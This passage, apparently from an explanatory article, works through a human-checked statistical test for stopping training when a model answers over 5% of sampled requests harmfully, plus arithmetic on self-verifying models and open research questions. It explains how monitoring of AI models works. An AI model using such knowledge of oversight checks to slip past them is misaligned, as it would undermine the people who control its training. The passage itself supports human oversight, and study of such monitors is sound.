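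Such a monitor can provide a statistical guarantee if people check the model's answers to new test requests. Suppose a developer wants to stop training if the model answers more than 5% of a chosen class of requests harmfully. After each of up to 20 rounds, the developer draws 117 new requests at random from that class, and people check one answer to each. Training continues only if all 117 answers are safe. A model over the limit has less than a 0.25% chance of passing one test, so the chance that any such model passes in 20 rounds is below 5%.

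The whole run needs at most 2,340 checks. The guarantee holds however the model was trained, provided that the human verdicts are reliable and the test requests represent the ones that matter. A model that gives harmful answers only 1% of the time would still fail about 69% of the time, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few harmful answers.

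### What is impossible and what is only unproved

Some gaps can't be closed without outside information, whatever the algorithm. For example, suppose nothing in the starting model or the training inputs shows whether users want firm recommendations or neutral lists. A monitor with access only to the model and its outputs then can't determine whether the model suits them. Asking the users would provide the missing information, which more computation can't supply.

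Countdown puzzles and formal proofs are different because the correct verdict follows from the question, so a model could in principle check its own answers perfectly. In the calculation at the start, the odds of a correct answer grow by at least half in every round if the verifier always accepts correct answers at least 1.5 times as often as wrong ones and training exactly reproduces the accepted answers. A model that starts with 20% of its answers correct would exceed 95% after 11 rounds. Closing the gap still requires a proof that the verifier stays that good while training changes it.

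No one has yet proved that a critic's skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, or that practical fine-tuning stays within the limit that, in theory, saved data imposes. Experiments could settle much of this for particular models. Researchers could also run Jia's method with human labels and vary the number of labels per round to find out how few are enough in practice.

People still have to set the standard for these remedies. Before the first safety test, they have to decide which requests count as harmful, whether 5% is an acceptable limit, and who will judge the answers.
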